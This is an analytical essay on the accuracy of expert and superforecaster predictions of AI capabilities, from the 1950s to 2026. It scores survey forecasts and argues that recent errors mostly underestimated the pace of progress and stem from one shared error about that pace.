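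Some of the 2023 shift may also come from a change in who answered, since AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six that year. Following the same people over time avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues did this for 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019. The group's aggregate date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

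A larger group has since moved the other way. LEAP's panellists twice rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expert rating rose by 0.20 points in nine months and the average superforecaster rating by 0.39. Most participants barely changed their ratings, but 15% raised them by more than a point and 11% lowered them by more than a point.

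### The record before 2016

The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

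These were the views of a few prominent people. When Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, most said that human-level AI was at least 50 years away, so their answers have held up much better than Simon's. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) concludes that the early hype was real but that later accounts commonly exaggerate it. He finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973.

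Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012). More than a third were for 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade, and experts' dates were much like those of non-experts. Both patterns are reason to doubt the experts' forecasts. But people who publish predictions are not a random sample of their field, and most gave a single date with no range, so nobody can check those predictions for overconfidence.

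### Milestones from the 2016 survey

The 2016 ESPAI answers are better material, because they came with probabilities and many of the milestones were near. Patrick Levermore scored them in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He used the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

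The experts' median forecasts scored 0.21. By Levermore's count, they had expected nine milestones by early 2023, and ten had happened. He also found that their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29). So as of early 2023 there was no sign of bias in either direction, at least on this set of fairly narrow tasks.

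A score of 0.21 is only a little better than always answering 50%, and some individual forecasts were far off. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was producing passable ones in late 2022. 80,000 Hours points out that respondents in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, and that respondents in 2023 moved this forward to 2025, even though AI could arguably do it already.

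### The mathematics forecast

The largest miss so far is in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 respondents expected the solution of a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to take 27 years, until 2050. By December 2024 the median forecast had moved to about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, 21 months into that expected wait of almost 30 years, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

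Whether the researchers were also overconfident depends on where their ranges began. We can guess roughly from the 2023 answers about HLMI, in which the median 10% date was a quarter as far away as the median 50% date. If the same ratio held for their forecasts about mathematics, the typical 80% range began around 2032, about six years after the solution came.

LEAP's experts had the advantage of answering in mid-2025, and their question's condition was easier to meet because it also counted AI that substantially assisted in a solution. Murphy and colleagues report a median probability of 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. The 2027 forecast has a Brier score of (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. It would have been 0.01 if no solution had come by the deadline, and a well-calibrated forecaster who says 10% should average 0.09 over many such questions. The 2040 forecast has a better score of 0.16.

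Experts disagreed strongly about that later date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave a probability of at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. Those forecasts work out to scores of 0.04 or better for the first group and 0.49 or worse for the second.

One bad forecast doesn't prove that anyone is overconfident, but this one was far off. Todd writes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. He had himself given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

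### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is a member of the LEAP panel, and much of his review compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. Most of the errors are in the same direction.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (experts) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
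| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts expected AI to score 33% by the end of 2030 on a subset of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The subset had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five of them.

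METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert takes. The panel started from a baseline of 1.5 hours in April 2026. METR's next update came before the survey closed and put the time horizon close to what the experts expected for the end of the year.

A simple tally of these results would be misleading, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by July but cannot prove too high until the year is over. Scoring such forecasts early will turn up more underestimates than overestimates, even if the forecasters have no bias. Milestones expected in the 2050s raise the same problem, since only those that came early can be scored now. A fair test needs questions whose dates have passed. The figure for AI-assisted work meets this condition, as does a survey about 2025.

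AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) asked 421 people to predict the year's AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* later compared their answers with the results. The median forecast on benchmarks was mostly about right. Respondents had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open. o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this was already higher than the median score earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025, a year later, and those who answered after the announcement predicted much higher scores.

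At least one prominent forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that the quantities it predicted had moved at about 65% of the pace it described. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's annual rate was then around $65 billion, according to Todd.

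Todd judges that, overall, the leaders of AI companies were slightly optimistic about the pace of AI progress, AI experts underestimated it, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. He adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters for HLMI, which requires machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

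The superforecasters' low ranking is surprising because they earned the name by forecasting accurately. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues ran from June to October 2022 and described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them in AI. They first made forecasts alone, then debated them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. There were prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

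After months, the forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters had hardly converged. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2050 and 75% by 2100, and the experts gave higher chances for both dates.

Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also included near-term questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute scored in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The AI questions covered three benchmarks (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuaLITY for reading long passages) and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. The table gives the average probability that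 each group assigned to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuaLITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters did so by more. These questions had fixed dates, so early scoring can't explain the result. General optimism or pessimism about technology can't explain it either, because both groups overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the tournament's near-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters' skill at weighing past trends seems to have helped them less with AI, where the trend was steep and allowing for setbacks, though it looked sensible, lowered their scores.

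They have since caught up. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

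The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, but their median year was 2047.

Journalists could easily report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", dropping the condition. An expert who gave exactly those answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and would not reach 50% until about 2057. That is later than the 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 survey, which is odd because LEAP's milestone should be easier to reach. It leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people. Some of the difference may come from the requirement that most of the panel agree, which could take years.

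### One error or many

How strongly a list of underestimates suggests overconfidence depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose each of four results has a 10% chance of arriving before the start of a well-calibrated forecaster's range, and a 30% chance of arriving before the start of an overconfident forecaster's range. If the results are independent, all four arriving early is 81 times as likely for the overconfident forecaster (0.3⁴ / 0.1⁴). If a single surprise about the pace of AI decides all four, it is only three times as likely, because the four count as one result.

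The recent misses look much more like the second case. Faster models raise scores in programming, mathematics and reading at the same time, and revenue follows. Todd's account of his own mistakes supports this. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, and these forecasts were all too low. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. They tend to grow exponentially at first, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, and he underestimated what a small gain at a low score would lead to. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts were better afterwards.

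When forecasts of AI capabilities made between 2022 and early 2026 were wrong, they mostly underestimated the pace of progress, which points to bias and not just to narrow ranges. Narrow ranges may well have contributed, since a forecaster who was properly unsure about the overall pace would have widened every range. But because the forecasts shared an error about that pace, they amount to only one test of whether the ranges were too narrow.

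It also lets us measure the bias only once. Simon and his colleagues were biased in the opposite direction in the 1960s, and the 2016 respondents' forecasts were about on time until 2023. Adding a fixed correction to every future forecast would assume that the next error will be similar to the last one.

The people who predict benchmarks best will not necessarily be right about human-level AI. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted benchmarks about equally well. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree less about the next year's scores than about whether such scores will lead to machines that can do everyone's work.
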